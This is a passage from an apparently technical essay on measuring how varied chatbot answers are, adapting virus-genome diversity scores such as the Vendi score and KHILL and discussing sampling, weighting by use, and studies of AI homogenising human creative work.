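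The mean number of differences between pairs of genomes can also be calculated without naming variants, so the researchers compared it with the Vendi score in a simulation. They made 100 artificial genomes of 1,000 zeros and ones, each with about 50 random changes. They then changed one more digit in one genome and replaced more and more of the sample with copies of the result. As the copies spread, the mean number of differences rose in some runs and fell in others. The Vendi score at *q* = 1 tended to fall, though not clearly at first, while the score at very low *q* fell steadily. When the new variant began with 20 extra changes instead of one, only the low-*q* score fell consistently. The same pattern held when the copies kept mutating and were only near-duplicates.

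A short calculation explains why the mean distance is unreliable here. Suppose the old genomes differ from one another at *d* places on average and from the new variant at *D* places. If identical copies of the new variant make up a share *x* of a large population, the mean distance is

$$\bar d(x) = (1-x)^2 d + 2x(1-x)D$$

For small *x*, the mean distance rises if *D* is larger than *d* and falls if *D* is smaller. With *d* = 10 and *D* = 15, it rises to 11.25 when the copies make up a quarter of the population, returns to 10 when they make up half, and then falls towards zero. In the same way, if a chatbot adopted a new stock answer that was unusual enough, the mean distance between answers could rise while more people received the same text.

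In another simulation, five variants became more varied internally while the typical distance between variants stayed at 50. The Vendi score at *q* = 1 rose predictably, but the mean distance rose only weakly and noisily. With five variants of equal size, only about a fifth of pairs come from the same variant, so raising the distance within variants from 0 to 20 moves the overall mean from 40 to 44.

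The researchers also tried to locate an emerging variant by scoring the branches of a family tree reconstructed from shared mutations. Their tree for 5 December 2021 contained 6,686 British genomes, of which 3.7 percent were Omicron and the rest Delta. The Omicron branch stood out because its members were so alike. Its score exceeded 1 by less than half as much as the score of the least diverse Delta branch, and by less than a twenty-seventh as much as that of the most diverse one. However, the variant had already been named B.1.1.529 on 24 November, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Omicron SGTF case update*. The score could pick out Omicron without using the name, but the test gives no evidence that it would have done so earlier.

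A tree for 5 November 2020 provides better evidence of early warning. The Alpha variant made up 6.5 percent of the tree's 1,485 genomes and was the least diverse branch, and scientists had not yet formally classified it. But Nielsen and colleagues chose both dates knowing which variant was emerging, so these two successes don't show how often the least diverse branch would be a false alarm.

### KHILL and short strings

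Comparing two genomes letter by letter requires aligning them, so that an insertion in one does not shift every later letter out of place. Alignment is slow for large collections. Narechania, Bobo and colleagues (2022), in *Hill numbers at the edge of a pandemic*, avoid it by cutting each genome into overlapping strings of 19 letters. Their measure, KHILL, depends on how much the strings' frequencies differ between genomes:

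$$\text{KHILL} = \exp\left(\sum_s w_s \sum_i p_{si} \ln \frac{p_{si}}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $p_{si}$ is the share of string *i* among the strings of genome *s*, $p_i$ is its share in the whole collection, and $w_s$ is the weight of the genome. The logarithm is zero for a string that is equally common in the genome and in the collection. Identical genomes therefore have a KHILL of 1, while equally weighted genomes with no strings in common have a KHILL equal to the number of genomes. Two genomes that share half their strings count as 1.41 effective genomes if all the strings within each genome are equally common.

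A single replaced letter usually alters all 19 strings that contain it, which helps the measure detect small changes. To save time, the software compares only a small sample of each genome's strings. With this shortcut, Narechania and colleagues calculated a value for every day of the British pandemic from more than 2.5 million genomes. The curve had three main peaks, as Alpha, Delta and Omicron each displaced earlier versions of the virus. After each displacement, the value settled at about 1.03 effective genomes. The Delta peak came in May 2021, when restrictions were still keeping case numbers low.

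The published version, *Rapid SARS-CoV-2 surveillance using clinical, pooled, or wastewater sequence as a sensor* (2024), reports that KHILL could trace new variants "well before" they were named. Its *Supplemental Figures* (2024) support a weaker claim. They describe KHILL detecting Delta "in tandem" with its label from the standard naming software, on 21 April 2021, and Omicron "in step" with its label, as early as 3 December, nine days after Omicron received its scientific name. The researchers also sorted genomes by collection date, so the curve leaves out the time it took to sequence and share them. KHILL seems to have been about as quick as the labels in these two cases, which is still useful for a method that needs no labels.

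The main result does not depend much on string length. Narechania and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 31, and for all but the shortest, the peak between Alpha and Delta fell just after 1 May 2021. They also compared KHILL with the mean number of differences among 100 genomes a day. The two curves had similar shapes, but a straight-line fit explained only 42 percent of the variation, so the choice of measure affects the size of the rises and falls more than their general timing.

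The scores worked less well on sparse or noisy data. The South African curve, based on about 33,000 genomes, was much more erratic than the British one, though it showed peaks for Delta and Omicron. Wastewater from San Diego mixes fragments from many infected people, so the researchers compared whole days instead of individual genomes. They detected the arrival of Alpha and Omicron, but measurement noise hid the arrival of Delta, even though it had replaced earlier variants and dominated infections in the city by July 2021.

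A later study by a separate group shows that such a score can detect changes that a count of species misses. *Into the wild* (Herrera da Silva, Xavier and colleagues, 2026) tracked plant viruses on a 300-square-metre plot in Brazil from 2011 to 2022. The team found only one species in three of the first four years, so the Hill numbers for those years were 1. KHILL still fell over the period as the rarer variants of that species became scarcer. It then rose from 2016 to a peak in 2021, when all five species were present. A measure based on the branch lengths of the viruses' family tree followed a similar course, which makes the rise more credible, although the team collected only about 35 plants a year.

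KHILL does not show which mutations are spreading or what they do. The American Museum of Natural History's *New Software Flags Emergence of COVID Variants* describes KHILL as a way to warn officials that a new strain is emerging and that they need more detailed tools. A diversity score for chatbot answers would have the same limitation. A fall in the score could prompt someone to read the answers, but it would not by itself show which opinion or phrase had become dominant.

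### What carries over to chatbot answers

Comparing items directly, without fixed categories, would be at least as useful for text as for viruses. If one researcher sorted answers about closing a city centre to cars into "for" and "against" and another sorted the same answers into twenty lines of argument, they could find different trends, as happened with Pango and Nextstrain.

Researchers should also compare equal numbers of answers from each period, because many online services keep more records as they grow and KHILL depends on sample size. When Narechania and colleagues added Delta genomes to a sample one at a time, KHILL rose before levelling off at about 1.05.

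Nielsen and colleagues warn against removing duplicates or near-duplicates, a common step in preparing genomes for a family tree. Researchers often do the same with collections of text. If half of the people who ask a chatbot for a motto receive the same one, that repetition is the finding, and keeping only one copy of each motto would remove the evidence for it.

Time windows need more adaptation, because a virus population changes a little every day, whereas a company can replace its chatbot's model for everyone at once. A week that includes a release would mix answers from two models. Suppose the old model nearly always compares time to a river and the new one nearly always compares it to a thief. During a gradual switch, the score would rise until about half of users had the new model and then fall back, as it does when one variant displaces another. A researcher who took a "before" measurement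 midway through the switch would report a loss of variety, even though the two models were equally repetitive. Separate measurements before and after each release would avoid this error.

### Where genomes and texts differ

Counting mismatches works well for SARS-CoV-2 because all its genomes use the same four letters, have nearly the same length and can be lined up against a common reference, so each position in one genome can be compared with the matching position in another. Chatbot answers have no such matching positions, and similar wording does not guarantee similar meaning. "The council should close the centre to cars" and "The council should not close the centre to cars" differ by one word but recommend opposite policies, while two answers with the same meaning may share hardly any words.

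KHILL could in principle run on text, since comparing strings of letters would not require alignment, but it would then measure wording. Narechania and colleagues note that KHILL builds on the exponential of Shannon entropy, which language researchers call perplexity. In tests of language models, however, perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts a given text, not how varied its answers are.

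Even for viruses, counting mismatches gives only a rough measure of how important the differences are. Some mutations help the virus escape immunity and others do nothing, so Nielsen and colleagues suggest weighting mutations by their effect. Virologists can base the weights on laboratory measurements, such as how well an altered virus binds to a receptor. For text, the weights would need to reflect how much a difference matters to readers, which depends on the text's purpose. A change of tone may be trivial in a recipe but important in a letter of condolence.

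Nearly identical virus genomes usually come from a recent common ancestor, so a large group with low diversity suggests that something new is spreading fast. Chatbot answers do not descend from one another in this way. Two models may give the same answer because they learned from the same text, because one company trained its model on another's output, or because the answer is correct. Chatbot answers also have no natural family tree to divide into branches, so a researcher looking for the equivalent of the Omicron branch would first have to group the answers by similarity, and the result would depend partly on the grouping method.

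Unlike a virus, a fixed model does not accumulate mutations. Its answers to a fixed set of questions should vary by chance around a constant level until the provider changes the model or its settings, so a steady drift like Delta's would need another explanation. In records of real use, the obvious explanation is that people have started asking different questions. Virologists don't have this complication because genomes are not responses to questions.

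Virologists can also check a diversity score against counts of illness. In *Viral genetic variability in wastewater predicts changes in community infection levels*, Dustin Hill and colleagues analysed 12,290 wastewater samples from New York State. Their three diversity measures, including the average difference between sequences, rose with cases and hospital admissions, with rank correlations above 0.8. The news site The Microbiologist reports that diversity changed one to two weeks before admissions rose. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm done by uniform chatbot answers, so a chatbot score would need other checks.

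Uneven sampling is a problem in both fields. Nielsen and colleagues warn that if laboratories collect too many closely related genomes, the genomes will look like a low-diversity group but have no evolutionary significance, and that more data will not correct the error. In England in late 2021, laboratories sequenced only about a tenth of positive tests and gave priority to groups such as hospital patients and international travellers. Chatbot records could be skewed similarly. If a thousand pupils paste in the same homework question during one week, the chatbot's answers will form a tight cluster even if the chatbot has not changed.

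## Collecting the answers people receive

Researchers can collect chatbot answers by putting a fixed set of questions, called a prompt panel, to every model, or by studying logs of people's conversations. A panel allows like-for-like comparisons between models and dates. Logs show what people ask and what they get back, but they are private, and the few researchers can see come from unusual groups of users.

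### Prompt panels

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used a typical panel of 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each request once, at a temperature of 1 and with no unlikely tokens discarded. Because the requests and settings were the same for every model, differences between the answers come from the models or from chance, and anyone can repeat the exercise with later models. One answer per request is enough to compare models on average, but not to measure how much a single model's answers to the same request vary.

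Most of their requests came from Infinity-Chat, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues built for the study that produced the identical mottoes. They started with 37,426 non-toxic English requests to GPT-4, each between 15 and 200 characters long, from WildChat, a public log of roughly a million conversations. GPT-4o, a later model, sorted them by whether they allowed one valid answer or several, which left 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones. The panel consists of 100 open-ended requests, which people checked by hand.

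The mix of requests in Infinity-Chat reflects WildChat's users and these filters. Creative writing accounts for 58 percent of the open-ended requests and brainstorming for 15 percent, with some requests counted in several categories. The 200-character limit excludes requests that include a pasted draft or a long description of a situation.

A panel also leaves out the information a chatbot has about its user. Researchers usually send requests through a programming interface, with no earlier conversation. The ordinary app adds the company's instructions and may add the user's saved preferences and details from past conversations. Someone who told a chatbot last month that they are vegan and have no oven should get a different dinner suggestion than a new user would. A panel could therefore understate the variety across users, and Patel and colleagues list the user's role among the things their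 analysis does not cover. Differences in how people word a request may add less variety than one would hope, since Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrases of the same request still produced answers with identical phrases.

Researchers also cannot question a model after its provider has withdrawn it, so a panel that starts today can collect answers from older models only if they are still in service.

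### Logs of real conversations

WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, are open to any researcher. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat's Australian conversations. But according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), these logs skew towards technical users because the people in them chose to use a non-standard website.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a different method, data donation. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and share their complete ChatGPT histories. A script on each person's device removed names and contact details before the histories were shared. This produced 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The exports contain both users' messages and ChatGPT's replies, with dates and information about the model, so they preserve answers that no panel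 could collect now.

The donors came from Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Two thirds were men, and a smaller share held salaried office jobs than in the general population. The median donor had 60 conversations but the mean was 162, so heavy users supplied a large part of the collection. If one of them had asked for hundreds of similar product descriptions, a diversity score for the pooled answers would partly measure that person's habits.

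People ask different questions in any log, so the variety of the answers depends on the variety of the questions. A panel avoids this by fixing the questions. The two sources work best together, because logs provide realistic questions and show how often people ask each one, while a panel provides comparable answers.

### What companies publish

The companies hold far more complete records but publish them as summaries. The best-known is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and outside academics that has the same title as the donation study. The researchers used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults used the service. Nearly 80 percent of the conversations were for practical guidance, information seeking or writing.

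The study's core analysis took one user message from each of 1.1 million conversations, according to *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary on Solveo's company blog. The study is therefore a good guide to what people ask for, but it contains little about the answers. The analysis left out logged-out users, people under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their data used for training. No human read the messages, according to United Nations University's account of the study.

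Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its Claude models by topic, and the company's later Economic Index reports sort them into work, coursework and personal use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that outsiders cannot re-analyse either company's figures, because neither releases the conversations. They also object that the categories are too broad. When they used a program to find topics within each country, it found Urdu-English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria, which OpenAI's scheme had merged into general headings. A researcher who weights answers by such headings could miss a loss of variety in one of these uses.

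Usage figures are becoming more current. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, and anyone can download it. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company could run diversity scores on its own records and publish only the results, without revealing anyone's conversations.

European law may give outside researchers more access to the answers people receive. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to Search Engine Journal, the resulting duties include giving access to vetted researchers who study systemic risks. The law firm Slaughter and May says OpenAI must comply by January 2027. It is unclear how much this will help. The roughly 159 million European users OpenAI reported were users of ChatGPT's search function, so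 researchers may struggle to get answers that involved no search. They would also have to argue that uniform answers are a systemic risk. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

### Weighting answers by use

For a study of what the public receives, the abundance of a kind of answer should be its share of all the answers people get. Let $w_{mt}$ be the share of all received answers that come from model *m* on topic *t*, and let $p_{i \mid mt}$ be the share of kind *i* among those answers. Then

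$$p_i = \sum_m \sum_t w_{mt}\, p_{i \mid mt}$$

Giving every model the same weight can get even the direction of a change wrong. Suppose three chatbots suggest hobbies. Chatbot A gives 80 percent of the answers people receive, and B and C give 10 percent each. All three then get an update. If the hobbies count as completely different, the Leinster-Cobbold index and the Vendi score both equal the Hill number, which the table gives for *q* = 2:

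| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | half pottery, half chess | all pottery |
| Chatbot B | all pottery | all chess |
| Chatbot C | all pottery | all birdwatching |
| Score with equal weights | 1.38 | 3.00 |
| Score with weights by use | 1.92 | 1.52 |

With equal weights, the diversity score more than doubles. But the share of people told to take up pottery has risen from 60 to 80 percent, so the score weighted by use falls.

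Finding the right weights is harder than applying them. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions among six chatbots at more than 81 percent in September 2026, when no rival reached 10 percent. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts only web visits, among seven chatbots in October, and reports 56.6 percent for ChatGPT, 24.7 percent for Gemini and 11.7 percent for Claude. Both use estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, so most of the gap probably comes from counting apps.

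The choice between these figures strongly affects the score. If each chatbot always gave a single answer unlike any other chatbot's, the score at *q* = 2 would be about 2.5 with the web shares and about 1.5 with the session shares. Equal weights would give 7 and 6, respectively. The choice also affects trends. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of web traffic falling from about 76 to 53 percent in a year, which would raise the score even if every model stayed the same, but those figures leave out the apps.

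None of these sources counts answers. One session can contain a single question or fifty, and website traffic does not show which of a company's models replied. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which also uses web traffic, warns that its figures miss chatbots built into other software. They also miss the AI summaries that appear above search results.

The formula also requires the share of answers for each combination of model and topic, which can differ greatly from the product of the two overall shares. Suppose one chatbot gives 80 percent of all answers and a rival gives the other 20 percent. If programming makes up 5 percent of the first chatbot's answers and half of the rival's, the rival supplies 71 percent of all programming answers. Real users seem to divide in a similar way. The OECD found that visitors to Claude's site were especially likely to visit GitHub and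 LinkedIn, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's visitors favoured YouTube and Instagram.

The Leinster-Cobbold index can use the weights directly as abundances. The Vendi score accounts for abundance through repeats in the sample, so the simplest approach is to draw answers in proportion to use. Multiplying each similarity $k(x_i, x_j)$ by $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, instead of dividing the whole table by *n*, is equivalent and lets a researcher collect 50 answers from every model and try several sets of weights afterwards. But 50 answers from the most popular chatbot would then represent most of what the public reads.

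### Why larger samples look more varied

A kind of answer that makes up 1 percent of a model's output has a 39.5 percent chance of appearing among 50 answers and a 99.3 percent chance among 500. Larger samples therefore contain more rare kinds. If a researcher collected 50 answers last year and 500 this year, they would probably find more kinds this year even if the model had not changed.

The bias is worst at low orders. At *q* = 2, a researcher can remove most of the bias by averaging similarity only over pairs of different answers before taking the inverse. That average has the same expected value at any sample size, but inverting it leaves a slight bias in small samples.

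For other orders, researchers can compare samples of equal size, as the virologists did with their subsets of 100 genomes, but this tends to understate the difference between a varied model and a repetitive one. Suppose that, for one question, a broad model has 100 equally common, completely different answers and a narrow model has 10. A sample of 50 will usually contain all 10 of the narrow model's answers but only about 40 of the broad model's, so the broad model will appear four times as varied instead of ten. If the narrow model replaced the broad one, a researcher would report a 75 percent loss of diversity when the true loss was 90 percent.

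### Coverage

The two samples differ in coverage, which is the share of a model's output that belongs to kinds of answer already in the sample. Common kinds count for more, so a sample that contains a model's three most common kinds of answer may cover 95 percent of its output while missing dozens of rare ones.

The ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost devised a way to estimate coverage from the sample alone, which Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, apply to factual claims in chatbot answers:

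$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{2f_2}{2f_2 + (n-1)f_1}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, $f_1$ is the number of singletons (kinds that appear exactly once) and $f_2$ is the number of doubletons (kinds that appear exactly twice). If we remove one answer from the sample, the rest will contain another of its kind unless the removed answer was a singleton. The fraction of answers that are singletons, $f_1/n$, is therefore roughly the chance that a further answer would be of a new kind. The expression in large brackets is a small correction, usually close to 1.

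Suppose that among the broad model's 50 answers, 31 kinds appear once, 8 appear twice and 1 appears three times. Then

$$C = 1 - \frac{31}{50}\left(1 - \frac{2 \times 8}{2 \times 8 + 49 \times 31}\right) = 1 - 0.62 \times 0.990 = 0.386$$

The estimated coverage is 39 percent, and the true coverage is 40 percent because the sample contains 40 of 100 equally common kinds. If each of the narrow model's ten kinds appears at least twice, its sample has no singletons and an estimated coverage of 100 percent.

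To compare the models fairly, the researcher randomly discards answers from the narrow model's sample until its coverage is also about 39 percent. That takes it down to about five answers, which contain 4.1 kinds on average:

| | Narrow model | Broad model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of kinds | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Kinds in samples of equal size | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Kinds at equal coverage | 4.1 | 40 | 9.8 |

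Comparing the models at equal coverage recovers nearly the whole difference between them because each model's answers are equally common. The ratio would be less exact if some answers were more common than others. The individual figures of 4.1 and 40 are not estimates of how many answers each model has.

Matching the lowest coverage left 45 of the narrow model's 50 answers unused. Sampling each model until it reaches a high coverage target would be better. Reaching 90 percent coverage would take about 22 answers from the narrow model and about 230 from the broad one.

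The estimate has a more serious limitation for chatbot text because it requires sorting the answers into kinds. If every answer is worded differently and counts as its own kind, then $f_1 = n$ and $f_2 = 0$, and the estimated coverage is zero however large the sample. Finer sorting tends to produce more singletons, so the researcher has to use the same sorting rule for every model. After matching the samples, they can still calculate a similarity-weighted score on the remaining answers.

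The estimate also assumes the answers are independent draws. Fifty runs of one panel question meet this condition, but fifty answers from one person's history do not, because one answer often leads to the next. High coverage on a panel applies only to that panel's questions, which may not represent what people ask.

### How the Vendi score grows with the sample

The Vendi score can be computed without sorting answers into categories, but it also depends on sample size. Friedman and Dieng note that the entropy behind the score comes out too low on average, and that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, so quadrupling the sample would halve it.

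Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* that the sample size needed in practice depends on the similarity function. One of their datasets contained 400,000 paragraphs written by GPT-4 about 100 countries. With cosine similarity, the score at *q* = 1 soon levelled off as the sample grew. With a Gaussian similarity function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two embeddings grows, the score was still climbing at 20,000 paragraphs. Much larger samples are impractical because the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the sample size.

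The difference comes from the number of independent patterns each function allows. With cosine similarity, the number of non-zero eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so new texts eventually stop adding patterns, whereas a Gaussian function has no such limit. Ospanov and Farnia suggest keeping only the largest *t* eigenvalues and spreading the remaining weight evenly among them, which makes the score settle once the sample is somewhat larger than *t*.

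Even with cosine similarity, the samples in chatbot studies are small for a score of this kind. Ospanov and Farnia's score for a collection of photographs, using embeddings of 768 numbers, had nearly settled at 5,000 images. Jiang and colleagues had 50 answers per question, so a Vendi score at *q* = 1 could still be far below the value it would reach with more answers.

Higher orders are much less prone to error from small samples. Ospanov and Farnia prove that for orders of 2 and above, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the similarity function or the length of the embeddings. In the earlier example, where all answers have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, going from 50 to 500 answers roughly doubles the Vendi score at *q* = 1 but raises it only from 2.00 to 2.04 at *q* = 2.

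Their guarantees do not cover orders below *q* = 1, including the 0.1 to 0.5 that Pasarkar and Dieng recommend. A researcher using those orders to look for disappearing answers can score increasingly large subsets of the sample and plot the scores against subset size. If the curve is still rising at the full sample, the score partly reflects how many answers the researcher collected.

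## Separating users, topics and models

The diversity score for all the chatbot text the public receives can fall for several reasons. Each person may get less varied answers, different people's answers may become more alike, or people may ask more often about subjects on which the chatbot always gives the same answer. To tell these apart, a researcher has to group the answers by user, topic or model, and measure the variety within groups separately from the variety between them.

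### Within-group and between-group diversity

Ecologists face the same problem with a forest that has several sites. They call the average diversity inside the sites alpha, the diversity added by differences among sites beta, and the diversity of the whole forest gamma. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) defines versions of all three that account for similarity.

Let $w_j$ be the share of all answers that went to group *j*, and $D_j$ the Leinster-Cobbold index of that group's answers alone. At *q* = 1, the within-group diversity is an average in which each group's diversity is raised to the power of its share:

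$$D_{\text{within}} = \prod_j D_j^{\,w_j}$$

The between-group diversity depends on how much more ordinary an answer is inside its own group than in the whole pool. If $p^{(j)}$ lists the abundances inside group *j* and $p$ those in the pool, then

$$D_{\text{between}} = \exp\left(\sum_j w_j \sum_i p^{(j)}_i \ln \frac{(Zp^{(j)})_i}{(Zp)_i}\right)$$

Multiplying the within-group and between-group indexes gives the total index for the pooled answers. When different kinds of answer are treated as having no similarity, the between-group formula is the same as the one for KHILL, with users in place of genomes and answers in place of strings. The between-group index then ranges from 1, when the groups have the same mix of answers, to the number of groups, when they are equal in size and share no answers.

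Suppose Ana and Ben ask a chatbot for dinner ideas, and every idea is equally common and unlike the others:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's answers | soup, curry | soup, curry, salad |
| Ben's answers | omelette, pizza | soup, curry, salad |
| Within-user diversity | 2 | 3 |
| Between-user diversity | 2 | 1 |
| Total diversity | 4 | 3 |

Ana and Ben each get 50 percent more variety, but their combined variety falls by 25 percent. A study would find a gain if it measured users separately but a loss if it pooled them, which may be why some trends researchers have measured over time seem to contradict each other.

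Variety within a single answer can also raise the diversity score. Of the 750 answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 listed several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. Counting every metaphor in every answer gave a Hill-Shannon diversity of 6.23. In the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, it was 1.86. A user who receives a list gets more variety from one request, but if all users receive much the same list, the between-user diversity stays close to 1.

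The between-group value can drop below 1 with some similarity tables, such as one where a judge matches answer B with both A and C, but not A with C. If Ana gets A and C while Ben gets only B, the within-user diversity is 1.41 and the total is 1.15, so the between-user value is 0.82. The pool is less varied than the average user's answers because B resembles everything Ana received. A researcher who finds a value below 1 should check the similarity table before interpreting it.

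Reeve and colleagues also require that dividing a group into identical parts should not change the three values. If Ana spreads her requests over two accounts and gets the same mix of answers on each, the values stay the same. Jost's older method lacks this property when groups differ in size, because it averages the groups differently. The property matters for chatbot logs because one researcher might put all writing requests in a single category while another separates letters from essays.

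However, the total is guaranteed to equal the product of the other two only at *q* = 1, so that is the simplest order for this kind of analysis.

Small groups cause a more practical problem. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get soup half the time and curry the other half, but the log contains only one answer for each of them. If those two answers differ, the measured within-user diversity is 1 and the between-user diversity is 2, when the true values are 2 and 1. Few people ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly, so grouping real conversations by user will tend to underestimate the diversity of answers each person could get and overestimate the differences between people.

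*greylock* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that calculates all of Reeve and colleagues' measures. One of them, representativeness, measures how well a single group represents the whole. With two groups of equal size, it is 0.5 for a group that has nothing in common with the other and 1 for a group that matches the whole. In the dinner example, it rises from 0.5 to 1 for both Ana and Ben.

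The package's "alpha" option needs care because it divides each group's diversity by the group's share of the pool. In an example from ArnaoutLab's *greylock* documentation, a group of four invertebrates has an alpha of 3.54 at *q* = 0 and a group of five vertebrates has 2.30, although all nine animals together score only 2.16. The "normalized alpha" values, which leave out the division, are 1.57 and 1.28. If a user supplied 1 percent of the answers in a chatbot log, the "alpha" option would multiply that user's diversity by 100.

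### When people change the subject

Suppose people use a chatbot for two topics, unit conversion and story ideas. The answers on the two topics have nothing in common, with a diversity of 1.5 for conversions and 6 for stories. At first each topic makes up half of use. Later, conversions make up 80 percent:

| At q = 1 | 50/50 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-topic diversity | 3.00 | 1.98 |
| Between-topic diversity | 2.00 | 1.65 |
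| Total diversity | 6.00 | 3.26 |

The total falls by 46 percent although the chatbot answers every question as before. If stories had instead risen to 80 percent of use, the total would have risen to 7.5. At *q* = 2, with the same diversities for the two topics, the later total would be 2.31, but the product of the within-topic and between-topic values would be 2.60.

Changes in use can also hide an improvement. If the answers on both topics became 20 percent more varied while conversions grew to 80 percent of use, the total would fall from 6 to 3.9. With the topic weights fixed at 50/50, the total would rise to 7.2.

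Any comparison meant to reveal a change in the chatbot therefore needs fixed topic weights. This includes comparisons between releases of one model, and between rival models or countries, where users may ask about different things. Even the within-topic average needs fixed weights, since it fell by a third in the example although neither topic had changed. A study of the variety of answers the public receives should use each period's actual weights, but also reporting the fixed-weight score would show how much of the change came from what people asked.

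The choice of fixed weights still matters when topics change by different amounts. If only the diversity score for story ideas rose, from 6 to 9, the total would rise by 22 percent with the earlier weights and by 8 percent with the later ones. Economists face the same problem when they choose a base year for a price index, and it is sensible to report the results with both sets of weights.

Fixing the weights of broad topics may not be enough, because the questions within a topic can also change. Homework questions, for example, may shift from essays to arithmetic. This is another reason to use a prompt panel.

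Two users, Ana and Ben, may get different answers only because she asks about law and he asks about gardening. At *q* = 1, a researcher can divide the pool by topic and then divide each topic by user, and the total diversity is still the product of the parts. The variety between users within one topic, or preferably within one question, would shrink if a chatbot were giving everyone the same ideas.

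### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known early evidence that AI help can make individual stories more creative but also more alike. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

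Novelty ratings were 5.4 percent higher for writers offered one idea and 8.1 percent higher for those offered five. Usefulness ratings, which covered whether a story suited its readers and could become a published book, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 percent. The gains were mainly among writers who had done poorly on a creativity test beforehand.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale with a maximum of 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher than for unaided stories when writers were offered one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher when they were offered five. These increases are small, equal to 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, though that range depends heavily on the two most extreme stories. Because writers were randomly assigned, the offer of AI ideas probably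 caused the increases. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5 percent more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were.

The higher novelty ratings don't measure variety within each person's work, because each writer produced only one story. Raters saw six stories each, so they had little chance of noticing that a plot they found fresh also appeared elsewhere in the collection.

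*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) came closer to separating the two levels. It analysed 33 people who listed ideas for tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Everyone used ChatGPT for half the tasks and a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down" for the other half. People listed more ideas with ChatGPT. Each person's ideas were about as similar to each other as with the cards, so within-user diversity held steady, but different people's ideas were more alike, so between-user diversity fell. The sample was small, and everyone used a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

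The loss of diversity seems to depend partly on how people use the chatbot. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with plots that a model had written in the voices of ten characters. The resulting stories were about as diverse as those by unaided writers. In ordinary use, though, chatbots are not given a different character for each user.

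*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with generative AI to people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, which means that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity follows a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more like other people's work than 63 percent of unaided pieces are. Publication bias does not explain the effect.

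The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, rather than list uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, and that published essays and artworks have become more uniform since AI tools spread. Both findings rest on few studies, and other things may have changed between the earlier and later essays.

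An effect of this kind does not convert into a loss of effective ideas, because it is relative to the spread in each study and the studies measured similarity differently, some with embeddings and some with expert ratings. The analysis also compares work done with AI to work done without it, so it cannot show whether newer chatbots narrow people's work more than older ones did.

De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a small effect could matter because so many people use similar systems. A simple calculation supports them. If AI makes two people's work more alike only when both use it, the effect on the whole population grows with the square of the share who use it. AI would affect 1 percent of pairs when a tenth of people use it, and 25 percent when half do.

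### Whether more models bring more variety

People could try to regain variety by using different chatbots, but how much this can add depends on market shares as well as on the models. If one chatbot produces 80 percent of answers and another produces 20 percent, the between-model diversity at *q* = 1 cannot exceed 1.65, even if their answers are never similar.

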